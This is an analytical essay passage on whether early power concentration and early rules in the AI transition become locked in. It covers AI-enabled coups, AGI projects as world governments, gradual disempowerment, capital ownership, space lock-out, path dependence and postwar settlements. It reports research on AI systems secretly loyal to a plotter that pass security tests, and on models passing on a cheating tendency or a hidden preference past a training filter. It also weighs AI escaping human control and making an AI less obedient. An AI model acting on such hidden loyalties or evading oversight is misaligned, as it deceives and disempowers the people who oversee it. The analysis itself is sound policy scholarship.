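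National totals also hide how compute is divided between companies. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed a fivefold American lead in compute but still expected China to be only three to six months behind. It estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. If China held 15% and put two-thirds of it into a single project, that project would have 10%, the top of OpenAI's range. So the US could have a large national lead without any one company being able to slow down safely.

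The objection about China has most force against a long pause by America alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would set the US back by perhaps 1–2%, against a lead it puts at tenfold. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too, under an enforceable treaty.

A pause by American companies alone might slow China too. *America First*, a newsletter essay, notes that some people who fear being overtaken by China also say that Chinese companies make progress by copying public American models. If they are right, American companies could slow their rivals by slowing themselves, but only while the rivals were behind. If Chinese developers were copying models six months after release, they would catch up during a six-month pause, and could then advance only by doing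 their own research. Whether they overtook the US would depend on how much compute they could put into that research.

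## Would an early concentration of power settle the outcome?

A country with a large enough lead in AI can slow down without being overtaken, but it may also be able to dominate everyone else. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that one actor could overcome all opposition. If a president, a company or an alliance gained one during the transition, its choices could make many futures unreachable for everyone else. But past rulers have usually lost their power eventually, so an early concentration settles the outcome only if the AI transition makes it harder to undo.

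### Coups without soldiers

In March 1920, right-wing officers and politicians seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. A ruler needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the country, and both can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection and allow one person or a very small group to take over a country, even an established democracy. The simplest way would be for a head of government to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, so that he no longer needed anyone's support. The head of an AI project could also build systems that were secretly loyal to him. A military robot, for example, might pass every security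 test and join the coup only after the army had deployed it. Or a few senior people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain influence until they could stage a coup.

Much of this could happen legally. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, also for Forethought, Stefan Torges points out that governments will use advanced AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where legislatures see little and AI companies can't control how it is used. If machines replace the people who do this work, there may be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. An AI soldier could be trained to refuse, but a later government might retrain it.

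Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most advanced ones with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Audits work only if the auditors can find loyalties that someone has deliberately hidden, and rules work only if somebody can enforce them against the people in charge. Using several suppliers seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. If three companies each provide a third of an army's robots, a plotter inside one company controls only a third of them, though a president who lawfully commands the army would still control them all.

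The plotter would also be taking a risk. Once he had replaced everyone who might stop him with AI, nobody would be left to stop the AI. If its loyalty turned out to be faulty, the AI would end up with the power he had seized.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Kapp's failure and others like it show that refusals have mattered, but not how completely machines will replace the people who refuse, or whether legislatures will act before that happens.

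### The first AGI project as a government

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government. If developers can control AGI, somebody has to decide whom it obeys. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control every later system the AGI helped build. After a large intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

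This requires progress that is very fast, continues for a long time, and happens mostly inside the project. If the project depended on outsiders for chips or electricity, they would have leverage over it. Rivals must also fail to act in time. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule these conditions out, and lists other possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope. The note is unfinished, and its lead author doesn't plan to continue this line of research, so it is best read as describing a danger rather than forecasting one.

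A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army, can monitor the company, and can take it over. Only other countries could restrain a government's project, by threatening war or by withholding chip-making parts until they got a copy of the AI. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder for them to restrain. But the projects that are hardest for outsiders to stop also have the most people inside who might object.

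If a company did get that far, its AGI might answer to the chief executive, which would mean rule by one person. If the AGI formally answered to the board, the chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them, or start ignoring them. Even if the board kept control, a few large shareholders would govern the world. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democracies under a temporary agreement, with fixed votes for each country so that none can gain votes by creating digital citizens.

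MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of the note, illustrate the advantage with some arithmetic. Suppose that at any time there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the chance of an attempt at autocracy is 20%. If four leaders would all have to join in, it is 0.2 to the power 4, or 0.16%. The same calculation gives quite different answers under other assumptions:

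| Arrangement | Chance of an attempt at autocracy |
|---|---|
| One leader decides | 20% |
| All four must join in | 0.16% |
| Any three of the four are enough | 2.7% |
| All four must join in, but authoritarian politics can spread between countries | about 4% |
| All four must join in, and 50 sets of leaders hold office in turn | about 8% |

The fourth row assumes a 10% chance of a wave of authoritarian politics, during which each leader is 80% likely to be tempted, though each leader's overall chance of being tempted is still 20%. One reader of the post similarly objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with compatriots, so the same movement might capture several governments at once. MacAskill and Hadshar also favour giving larger countries more votes, partly to make the deal acceptable to the United States. If one country had most of the votes, the chance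 would go back to 20%.

Their argument still shows that needing several people's consent makes autocracy less likely, for the same reason that needing soldiers does. But another reader objected that elected politicians in democracies have never been able to gain so much power so quickly. The temporary agreement has the same weakness, because those in charge could refuse to renegotiate it when the time came, and there might be nobody strong enough to make them.

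### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. People influence them openly as voters and customers, but also because employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence could weaken through many small steps that each make sense at the time. A bank that kept human loan officers after AI had become cheaper and better would lose customers to banks that didn't. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in others, since wealth buys influence over politics and the media, which affect who becomes wealthy. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose control of society this way.

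Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that ruins workers will also badly hurt the government's finances. If the government instead gets 95% of its revenue from a few companies that run data centres, it can neglect the workers but must avoid upsetting the companies. Many governments that rely on oil money tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in how they are ruled. But Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it still is one. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter more than the money.

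Pensioners are also evidence against the argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. However, workers have their own reasons to support this spending, since pensioners are their parents and most workers expect to grow old. A whole population that had stopped working would have no similar protection unless AI systems cared about people or the law gave people a firm claim on what machines produced.

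If this process is real, it may be harder to reverse than a coup. The Berlin strikers knew whom to oppose, but here there might be no clear opponent and no identifiable moment when power changes hands, and elections could continue throughout. But a slow process also gives people time to notice and legislate, and people who can still vote could use their votes before they lose their economic influence.

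### Who owns the machines

In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that ownership alone could produce an extreme concentration of wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty held that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Like most economists, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Tools are of little use without people to handle them, so as the rich bought more tools, each tool earned less and wages rose. This kept the share of income from *capital*, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour, between 20% and 40% in developed countries.

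If robots can do any job, including making more robots, extra machines no longer need workers, so adding them doesn't push wages up or returns on capital down. Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, which is already very unequally owned. The *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it appears to be over 0.9. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, they think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

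In that case, the division of wealth at the moment wages stopped mattering would last indefinitely. Owners who saved more would pull ahead, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and people with no wage and nothing to invest can't catch up by saving. Poor countries would face the same problem, because they have grown quickly by combining imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been.

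The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but thinks it would approach 100% only in an extreme case. Either people would have to be worse than machines at everything, even after allowing for what each does comparatively well, or investment in new machines would have to stay worthwhile however many there already were. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because machines become obsolete sooner. If investors want a 5% return and a machine loses 10% of its value each year, they will keep buying until an extra machine earns 15%. If it loses 40%, they will stop at 45%, with far fewer machines. Capital's share might then level off at 60% or 70%.

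This weakens the prediction about inequality more than the worry about power. Take a country of ten people that produces 100 a year. Labour earns 60, which everybody shares equally, and one person owns all the capital, which earns 40. She gets 46 and the others get 6 each. If AI raises production to 1,000 and capital's share to 70%, she gets 730 and the others get 30 each. The others are five times richer, but her share of all income has risen from 46% to 73%, and she would have much more influence over what the country builds next.

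The other nine could still outvote her and tax her, so a concentration of wealth can be reversed as long as the government answers to them. But the tax is hard to time. Albrecht argues that taxing capital while firms still need workers hurts the workers too, because investors buy fewer machines and wages fall. Waiting until firms no longer need workers would avoid lowering their wages, but by then workers would have the least power to demand a share.

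In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that courts will keep protecting today's property rights after machines do all the work. Whoever controlled the police could ignore the shareholders, and AI systems that escaped human control might ignore them too. If they did, owning AI companies when people stopped earning money from work would do much less to settle the outcome than it appears to.

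### Would rivals catch up?

The most specific estimates of how long an early lead would last concern space. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) consider whether a country that got there first could keep others out. Keeping others out would matter because industry on Earth will eventually reach limits, such as the planet's capacity to absorb waste heat. Space has far more energy and materials, and solar panels in some orbits collect five to seven times as much usable energy per square metre as panels on the ground.

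A leader could occupy the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon, but this would add only an estimated 5–7% to a rival's costs on a trillion-dollar project. It could instead use force, with satellites that fire interceptors at rivals' rockets as they take off. Such a system might cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this, and is already planning a similar system, Golden Dome, to defend against missiles. But rivals could launch many rockets at once, shoot down the satellites or threaten war on Earth.

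The three give about a 10% chance that space simply reflects the existing balance of power on Earth, about 85% to a big lead from which a well-resourced follower could still recover, and about 5% to a decisive strategic advantage. The costs rest on existing prices for launches and equipment, so other people can check them. The probabilities are judgements about something that has never happened, and Stone and colleagues know of nobody who had priced such a lock-out before. If someone else put the chance of a decisive advantage at 2% or 15%, no available evidence could show who was right. The figures are still useful as a ranking. The three took up the question because they feared that an early leader in space could seize control of the long-term future, and after studying it they think a recoverable lead is much more likely.

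The 5% covers only advantages gained by shutting others out of space, so it doesn't include other ways of dominating the world. A rival that could overcome a lead may still fail to do so. If followers catch up nine times out of ten, the overall chance that the lead lasts is 5% plus a tenth of 85%, or 13.5%. If they catch up half the time, it is 47.5%. The difference between these two guesses matters more than any plausible error in the 5%.

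Followers are likely to be weakest relative to the leader while progress is fastest. Suppose one country is always six months behind another. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Once progress slows, the gap shrinks. So a leader might be able to dominate for only a short period, and would have to use that time, perhaps to secure a longer period of dominance, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity.

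A country with an early lead might choose not to use it to shut out rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses how SpaceX's new rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. Parrack, one of the guests, expects his country to build the means to lock rivals out of space but not use them.

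Rivals who catch up also solve only part of the problem, because competition between countries can prevent one of them from ruling the world while doing nothing for the people inside each. If a president used AI to abolish elections in the leading country, and another country caught up ten years later, the world would have two great powers again, but the citizens of the first would still have no vote.

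### Would a dictator give power back?

Dictators do sometimes yield. Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. But on the night of the vote, the head of the air force publicly admitted that Pinochet had lost, and the other commanders refused to give him emergency powers. He left partly because he still needed people who could refuse him. Chiang Ching-kuo, who tolerated a new opposition party in Taiwan and in 1987 ended 38 years of martial law, is a better example for optimists. But he too faced pressure, both from protesters and from the United States, which Taiwan relied on for its defence. A ruler with an army of machines and no serious foreign rival would face much less pressure, so people would have to hope that the ruler chose to give up power.

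In the past, each new ruler has brought another chance that power would be given back. Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of giving it back, and a new one takes over every 20 years. There is about a 65% chance that one of them will do so within two centuries. If the first ruler never dies, the outcome depends on that one person. A sincere change of heart might come too late if he had already told an AGI to enforce his constitution and ignore any later instructions, including his own.

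## Which early rules about AI are already becoming hard to change?

Most rules that are hard to change became so without anyone intending it, unlike a constitution that a ruler orders an AGI to enforce so that it lasts. People learn a rule, build things that depend on it and expect others to follow it, until replacing it would be more trouble than keeping it.

Economists have studied this mostly in technology. In W. Brian Arthur's model where a lead of more than twenty buyers decides the market, neither technique is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where the losing technique would have been better for the buyers as a group. In the numbers that Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 1 point for every ten previous buyers of A. Technique B starts at only 4 points but gains 3 for every ten previous buyers of B. Each buyer picks whichever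 is worth more at the time, so everybody picks A. A hundred buyers get 1,495 points in total this way, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

Changing course is cheap at the start. Paying the first twenty buyers to choose B, beginning with about 6 points and giving each one slightly less than the last, would cost about 63 points in total, and later buyers would then choose B without payment. Once ninety people have bought A, the same switch would require paying fifty buyers, beginning with about 15 points, and would cost about 380. The switch is still allowed, but it costs more with each person who buys A.

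Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) concludes that an economy can get stuck on an inefficient path that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can hardly shift. Expectations can make this worse, because people who think a technology will win have another reason to buy it. An early version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes an imaginary island where many people get cars at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. A dog running into the road might decide which side gets ahead, and soon everyone has to drive on that side.

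These results depend on *increasing returns*, meaning that a technique becomes more valuable as more people use it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it expands, because builders use the best dam sites first. Buyers then turn to other sources of power. In such a market, an early lead shrinks and the order in which buyers arrived stops mattering.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The best-known example is the order of letters on a keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 machines with this layout. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and one rival layout had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

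Then teachers began teaching touch typing on QWERTY. David names three conditions that made the layout hard to replace. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. The more QWERTY machines offices bought, the more reason typists had to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. And retraining typists was expensive, while rebuilding machines was getting cheaper. So manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, and by the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard.

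David also claimed that QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6%. The design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would cost more than it was worth, but notes that they never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win.

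Chance may have mattered less than David thought. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the first typewriters. Neighbouring typebars were the ones that jammed, so Sholes gave them letters that rarely occur together. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This weakens the story of a historical accident, but it makes QWERTY a better comparison for rules about AI, because the layout solved a real problem and stayed in use after that problem was gone.

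### Harmless, unlucky and avoidable

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with the victory of VHS video recorders over Betamax. They don't believe Betamax was better, so the later rows of this table are hypothetical.

| Degree | What happened | How it would apply to video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasted, but it was as good as any other | The two formats were equally good |
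| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | People could have known, and a better arrangement was feasible | Most buyers preferred Betamax but didn't know that others did too |

They think harmless and unlucky cases are common and avoidable ones are rare, because somebody can make money by replacing a bad standard. In the example with A and B, a company that owned B could sell it at a loss to the first twenty buyers and raise the price later. Laboratory evidence also supports their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experimental markets in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants who stayed with an inferior product, and found none.

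But this remedy requires an owner who can foresee the benefit and collect it, and rules often have no such owner. Puffert's example is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, modern wagons would have earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and regulations made railways either carry them at set rates or pay high compensation. The railways couldn't profit from switching, and the change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the coal industry. The regulations had made sense when Parliament was protecting wagon owners from the railways. Liebowitz and Margolis would still ask whether changing the law earlier would have cost more than it saved, and Puffert says the research on the wagons has not settled this.

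### Rules written for today's models

AI companies write documents, often called *model specs*, that describe how their models should behave, including what to refuse, whom to obey and when to admit uncertainty. OpenAI writes its spec for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. In Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, James Tillman gives four reasons why these temporary rules may still govern much more powerful systems. His evidence for them varies a great deal.

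Experiments support the claim that models can pass on their behaviour through training data. Companies train new models partly on text that older ones produced. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, kept only the records in which it had not cheated, and trained another model on them without the instruction. The new model still picked up a tendency to cheat, perhaps because the older model had considered cheating in its reasoning. In another, a model picked up a preference from an older model's answers, even though a filter designed to detect that preference had removed the suspicious ones. Models can also learn from what people write about AI on the internet, although later training mostly removes this effect.

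These experiments show that single traits can get through a filter, but not that a whole set of rules would survive a company's attempt to replace it. Tillman himself expects companies to be able to change specific, noticeable behaviours by training against them. He worries more about general attitudes and goals, which are harder to see.

His case for inertia inside companies rests on reasoning about how large organisations behave. Lawyers, engineers, managers and customers negotiate a spec, and nobody wants to repeat the process. Companies have fitted their training methods to the spec. After billions of conversations, they also know where the current rules go wrong, while new ones might fail in unfamiliar ways. The people who wrote the old rules are also proud of them. All this is plausible, but large rewrites are evidently still possible, since Anthropic replaced its first constitution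 for Claude, a list of principles from 2023, with a very different and much longer one in 2026.

Revising these rules might not be possible during an intelligence explosion. Tillman imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. Twelve doublings would make it about 4,000 times as capable, if capability could be measured that way. The people in charge would be making urgent decisions every day, and keeping the previous model's rules would feel safe, or they wouldn't notice they were making a choice. AI could help them write better rules, but it might be much better at research with a clear measure of success than at deciding what a good rule is. And if people suspected that the AI was working against them, they would be unlikely to let it rewrite its own instructions.

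Users are a third source of inertia. Tillman's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI had difficulty withdrawing because many people had grown attached to its manner. He also expects software companies to come to depend on how models behave, much as web browsers depend on standard error codes. A company whose product relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests would have to build its own filters if the model stopped refusing. David's three conditions all apply here. The software has to match the model, each new product built on the usual behaviour makes that behaviour more useful to others, and rebuilding products is expensive. But this inertia affects only existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet.

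Public expectations could also protect a rule. If everyone knows that AI models don't favour their makers or the government, a president who demanded a loyal model would visibly break a norm, and voters might object. Tillman supports this only with comparisons, such as the scrutiny that any change to the US Constitution receives. He says it is unclear how strong the effect will be. It could grow if only a few companies can train the best models, and weaken if many companies train models that behave differently.

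The rules already hard to change are probably the everyday ones, such as what a model refuses and how it talks to people. The rules that would matter most in the long run, such as how far an AI should trust its own moral judgement, seem easier to change today because little depends on them yet. They could quickly become hard to change if companies started letting AI make important decisions alone.

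### Keeping rules changeable

One answer is to choose rules now that will still be good for any future system. Tillman thinks few qualify, perhaps honesty and having no loyalty to small groups. He doubts that even *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct or shut it down, qualifies, because a perfectly obedient AI could help someone seize power.

He therefore recommends preparing for changes in advance. A company could write alternative specs, collect the training data and tests for them, try them on smaller models internally, and get the public used to the idea with limited releases. His own candidate is a version of Claude that relies more on its own view of what is good and less on obedience, which he admits is a disputed aim. I am less sure than he is that making changes easier is an improvement. Preparations that help a careful company make its AI less obedient could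 also help a reckless one do so sooner. Rules that are hard to change would also help protect an AI's impartiality from a president who disliked it. It seems safer to prepare alternatives for some rules and deliberately make others hard to change.

Tillman also wants companies to watch for what he calls "wet cement" moments, when models gain a new ability and nobody has settled how they should use it. For example, companies have hardly begun to decide how an AI agent should treat people other than its user. In one trial, a Claude model running a vending machine could give generous discounts to people who asked nicely, or bargain very hard. Models that can see a user's room through a camera will raise similar questions about what they should notice and mention. In Arthur's terms, this is the stage when paying the first few buyers would be enough to change the outcome.

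### Laws passed after a shock

Laws often change in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term *policy window* for a short period in which a problem has people's attention, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians are willing to act. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, both of which still exist. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Wars open such windows too. Governments signed the UN Charter within two months of Germany's surrender in 1945.

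Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the most important period for AI policy to fall between the wide use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Unemployment and international tension would make politicians willing to pass drastic laws, some wise and some disastrous, and these laws could shape how superintelligence is built and who controls it. He compares this to pouring the concrete for a dam, and cites the 1963 disaster at Vajont in Italy, where the dam held but a landslide into the reservoir sent a wave over the top, after engineers had ignored warnings about the mountainside.

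He thinks it is too early to design laws for superintelligence, because nobody knows enough about it. He recommends instead trying to reduce the shocks that would make good lawmaking impossible, by preparing for job losses, giving more countries access to advanced AI, and helping governments understand it. His argument assumes that the period between human-level AI and superintelligence will last for years. If it lasted only months, there might be no time to pass laws.

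History gives some reason to prepare specific proposals anyway. NASA took over the laboratories and staff of an aviation agency founded in 1915, and the PATRIOT Act included powers that the Justice Department had requested for years without success. When the opportunity came, lawmakers largely used what was already available, which was not always what they would have chosen after a calm debate. Leicht replies that most of the detailed proposals for superintelligence so far have turned out not to apply. But a specific proposal about something better understood, such as who may inspect an AI company, could still be useful whatever superintelligence turns out to be like.

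Lawmakers can also limit the damage from haste by setting an expiry date for a law. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in six weeks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced Congress to vote on them again, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, and they lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

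A review clause in an AI law only requires somebody to report on how the law is working. It is weaker than an expiry date, because the law stays in force if the legislature ignores the report. But an expiry date can end good rules as well as bad ones. If a law requiring safety tests for AI had one, a divided legislature could end the tests just by failing to agree, perhaps during a crisis.

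## Did the settlements after major wars fix the order that followed?

Rules that many countries have agreed on are harder to undo than a national law, which one legislature can repeal alone. The most far-reaching of these rules date from the few years after major wars, when policy windows are widest. If a short period can decide how the world works for decades, we should see it in these settlements. They make a rough test, because there have been few such wars and we can't observe what would have happened after 1945 under a different treaty.

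### Why a victor might limit its own power

A country that wins a major war gains a great deal of power just as the old rules have collapsed. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that it can then dominate the other countries by using its strength to win every dispute, abandon them, or build institutions that they accept and that might still serve its interests once its lead has gone. Weaker countries will join these institutions only if they believe that the victor won't dominate or abandon them later. To convince them, the victor practises *strategic restraint*, joining alliances and organisations whose rules limit its own power as well as theirs. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election accept defeat because the winners can't turn one victory into a permanent advantage.

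Suppose that without an agreement the victor would get 70 of the 100 points available in the first decade, but only 40 in each of the next four as the other countries recovered. Under common rules, countries would waste less on quarrels, so there would be 110 points a decade, with half going to the victor and half to the others. Over 50 years the victor would get 275 points instead of 230, and the others 275 instead of 270. But the victor would gain by breaking the rules in the first decade, when it could take 70 points instead of 55, and the others would gain by breaking them later, when they could take 60. The bargain helps both sides only if neither can easily leave, which is why Ikenberry emphasizes institutions that bind their members.

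Ikenberry expects such bargains to work best when the victor is far stronger than everyone else and when the countries are democracies, whose promises are easier to believe. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain led the talks, but a general guarantee of security failed because the governments couldn't make binding commitments. The most obvious example was Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible in 1919, and that President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness did much to ruin it. In 1945 the United States had a larger lead than Britain had in 1815, and its main partners in the West were democracies. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the NATO alliance, and signed a security treaty with Japan.

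Three cases can't show which condition mattered more, since both were most favourable in 1945. The Cold War could also explain why the Western countries stayed together. Ikenberry accepts that this makes the years before 1991 hard to interpret, so he looks at what happened next. Scholars who thought fear of the Soviet Union held the West together expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to become America's rivals again. Neither had happened by the time he published the book.

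In his review *Pushing Restraint*, the historian J. M. Roberts (2001) says Ikenberry's book leaves out too much history. In 1919 the United States sent its soldiers home so fast that it had lost most of its military power before the peace talks were properly under way. In 1945 its lead in power counted for little in Eastern Europe, because the Red Army was already there. Roberts also asks why Ikenberry skips the congresses of Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878, which contained the quarrels over the Ottoman Empire for a long time. These congresses are awkward cases for Ikenberry, since several of the governments involved were autocracies.

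### Who decided what went into the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter shows in more detail how much choice the drafters of a settlement had. The main source here is *Research note on the UN Charter*, which van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote for Forethought. It is based on 20 hours of work and no expert in the field has reviewed it, so its judgements about what could have gone differently are tentative.

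Fifty countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, after two months of talks, but most of its contents had been worked out earlier. Leo Pasvolsky, a US State Department official, began planning in 1939, and from early 1942 a committee met 45 times in nine months. By 29 December 1943 the American draft included a small council to handle security, a veto for the "Big Four" (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China), an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The four powers settled most of the rest at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between August and October 1944. American accounts understate Britain's influence because British officials let the Americans take the credit, to keep the support of American voters. The Soviet Union and China contributed little.

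At San Francisco, campaigners won three changes to the Charter: the word "education", a commitment to human rights with a commission, and a formal role for private organisations. The State Department had chosen which groups to invite, leaving out those that wanted a world government, and the delegates ignored even the invited groups on security and the veto. By the time the conference opened, with 2,300 journalists attending, the best chance to influence the important parts of the Charter had passed.

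Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that some kind of veto was close to inevitable. The US Congress insisted on one, and the Soviet Union would then have demanded the same. The Big Four could also block any change that smaller countries proposed to their draft. The drafters remembered the League of Nations, which Wilson had designed after the First World War but the Senate had refused to let the US join. Gladwyn Jebb, who led the British planning, thought the League was about as perfect as a human mind could make it but failed because the great powers disagreed on essential things.

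France's permanent seat on the Security Council was much less certain. Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence in the West, and the French needed persuading to accept. The seat clearly meets two of MacAskill's conditions for an effect that doesn't wash out, since France could easily not have received it and has held it for 80 years. Its importance is harder to judge. In 2003 France's threat to veto a resolution on war in Iraq led the United States and Britain to drop the resolution, but they invaded anyway. The permanent members' veto power has mattered much more, but if it was almost inevitable, the outcome of the Second World War decided it rather than the drafters.

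The scope of the veto is a better candidate for a choice that was both open and important. The Charter exempts "procedural matters" but doesn't define them. Van der Merwe and Hadshar argue that the decisive norms formed within a couple of years of the signing, when great powers used the veto on matters well beyond war and peace. The Soviet Union, for example, used it to block countries from joining the UN. This habit made the UN fairly ineffective throughout the Cold War. But they add that, given the hostility between the superpowers, this outcome may have been very likely whatever the Charter said.

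Amending the UN Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of the General Assembly and all five permanent members, so each of the five can also block the removal of its own veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar count five amendments, all between 1965 and 1973, which made room for the many new members after decolonisation. The Security Council now has ten rotating members instead of six. It takes seven of them to block a resolution, while a single permanent member can still do so alone. A conference to reconsider the whole Charter was due in 1955 but never took place.

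Members have found ways to change the rules of the UN Charter without changing its text. The Charter requires the votes of all five permanent members of the Security Council, but an abstention doesn't count as a veto. In 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's seat from the Nationalist government in Taiwan to the People's Republic, and after 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Other clauses have never had any effect. Under Article 43, countries were to sign agreements "as soon as possible" to supply the Council with troops, but none has done so, according to the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) in *Silicon Sovereigns*.

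### The order of 1949 was not the plan of 1944

In Engelsberg Ideas' *World order*, the historian Daniel Sargent argues that the postwar order had no coherent design. He compares it to a cathedral, which people keep extending, repairing and putting to new uses, rather than to a modern building that follows a blueprint.

The planners of 1944 wanted institutions for the whole world. At Bretton Woods they designed the IMF to make currencies convertible again, while leaving governments more freedom to manage their economies than the old gold standard had. They expected the Soviet Union to join, and Washington was shocked when Soviet diplomats announced in late 1945 that it would not. The United States was also preoccupied with its own affairs. It produced 60% of the industrial world's output, but it cut off wartime aid to its allies within weeks of Japan's defeat. When the economist John Maynard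 Keynes asked for a massive loan for Britain, he got $3.75 billion on painful conditions.

Sargent thinks fear of communism changed this. President Truman used that fear to win votes for the Marshall Plan, which paid for Europe's recovery, and in 1949 the United States joined NATO, its first peacetime alliance of this kind. In East Asia it signed separate treaties with individual countries. The resulting order covered only part of a divided world and depended more on American protection than on universal rules.

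The economic rules lasted about 25 years. After a dollar crisis in 1971, the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and IMF members then gave up fixed exchange rates and loosened their controls on the movement of money. The IMF's founders had meant it to protect governments' freedom to manage their economies, but it became an advocate of global free markets. NATO survived, but in the late 1960s Congress nearly cut off funding for American troops in Europe. Sargent thinks the United States might well have left in the 1950s if Dwight Eisenhower had not taken control of the Republican Party in 1952.

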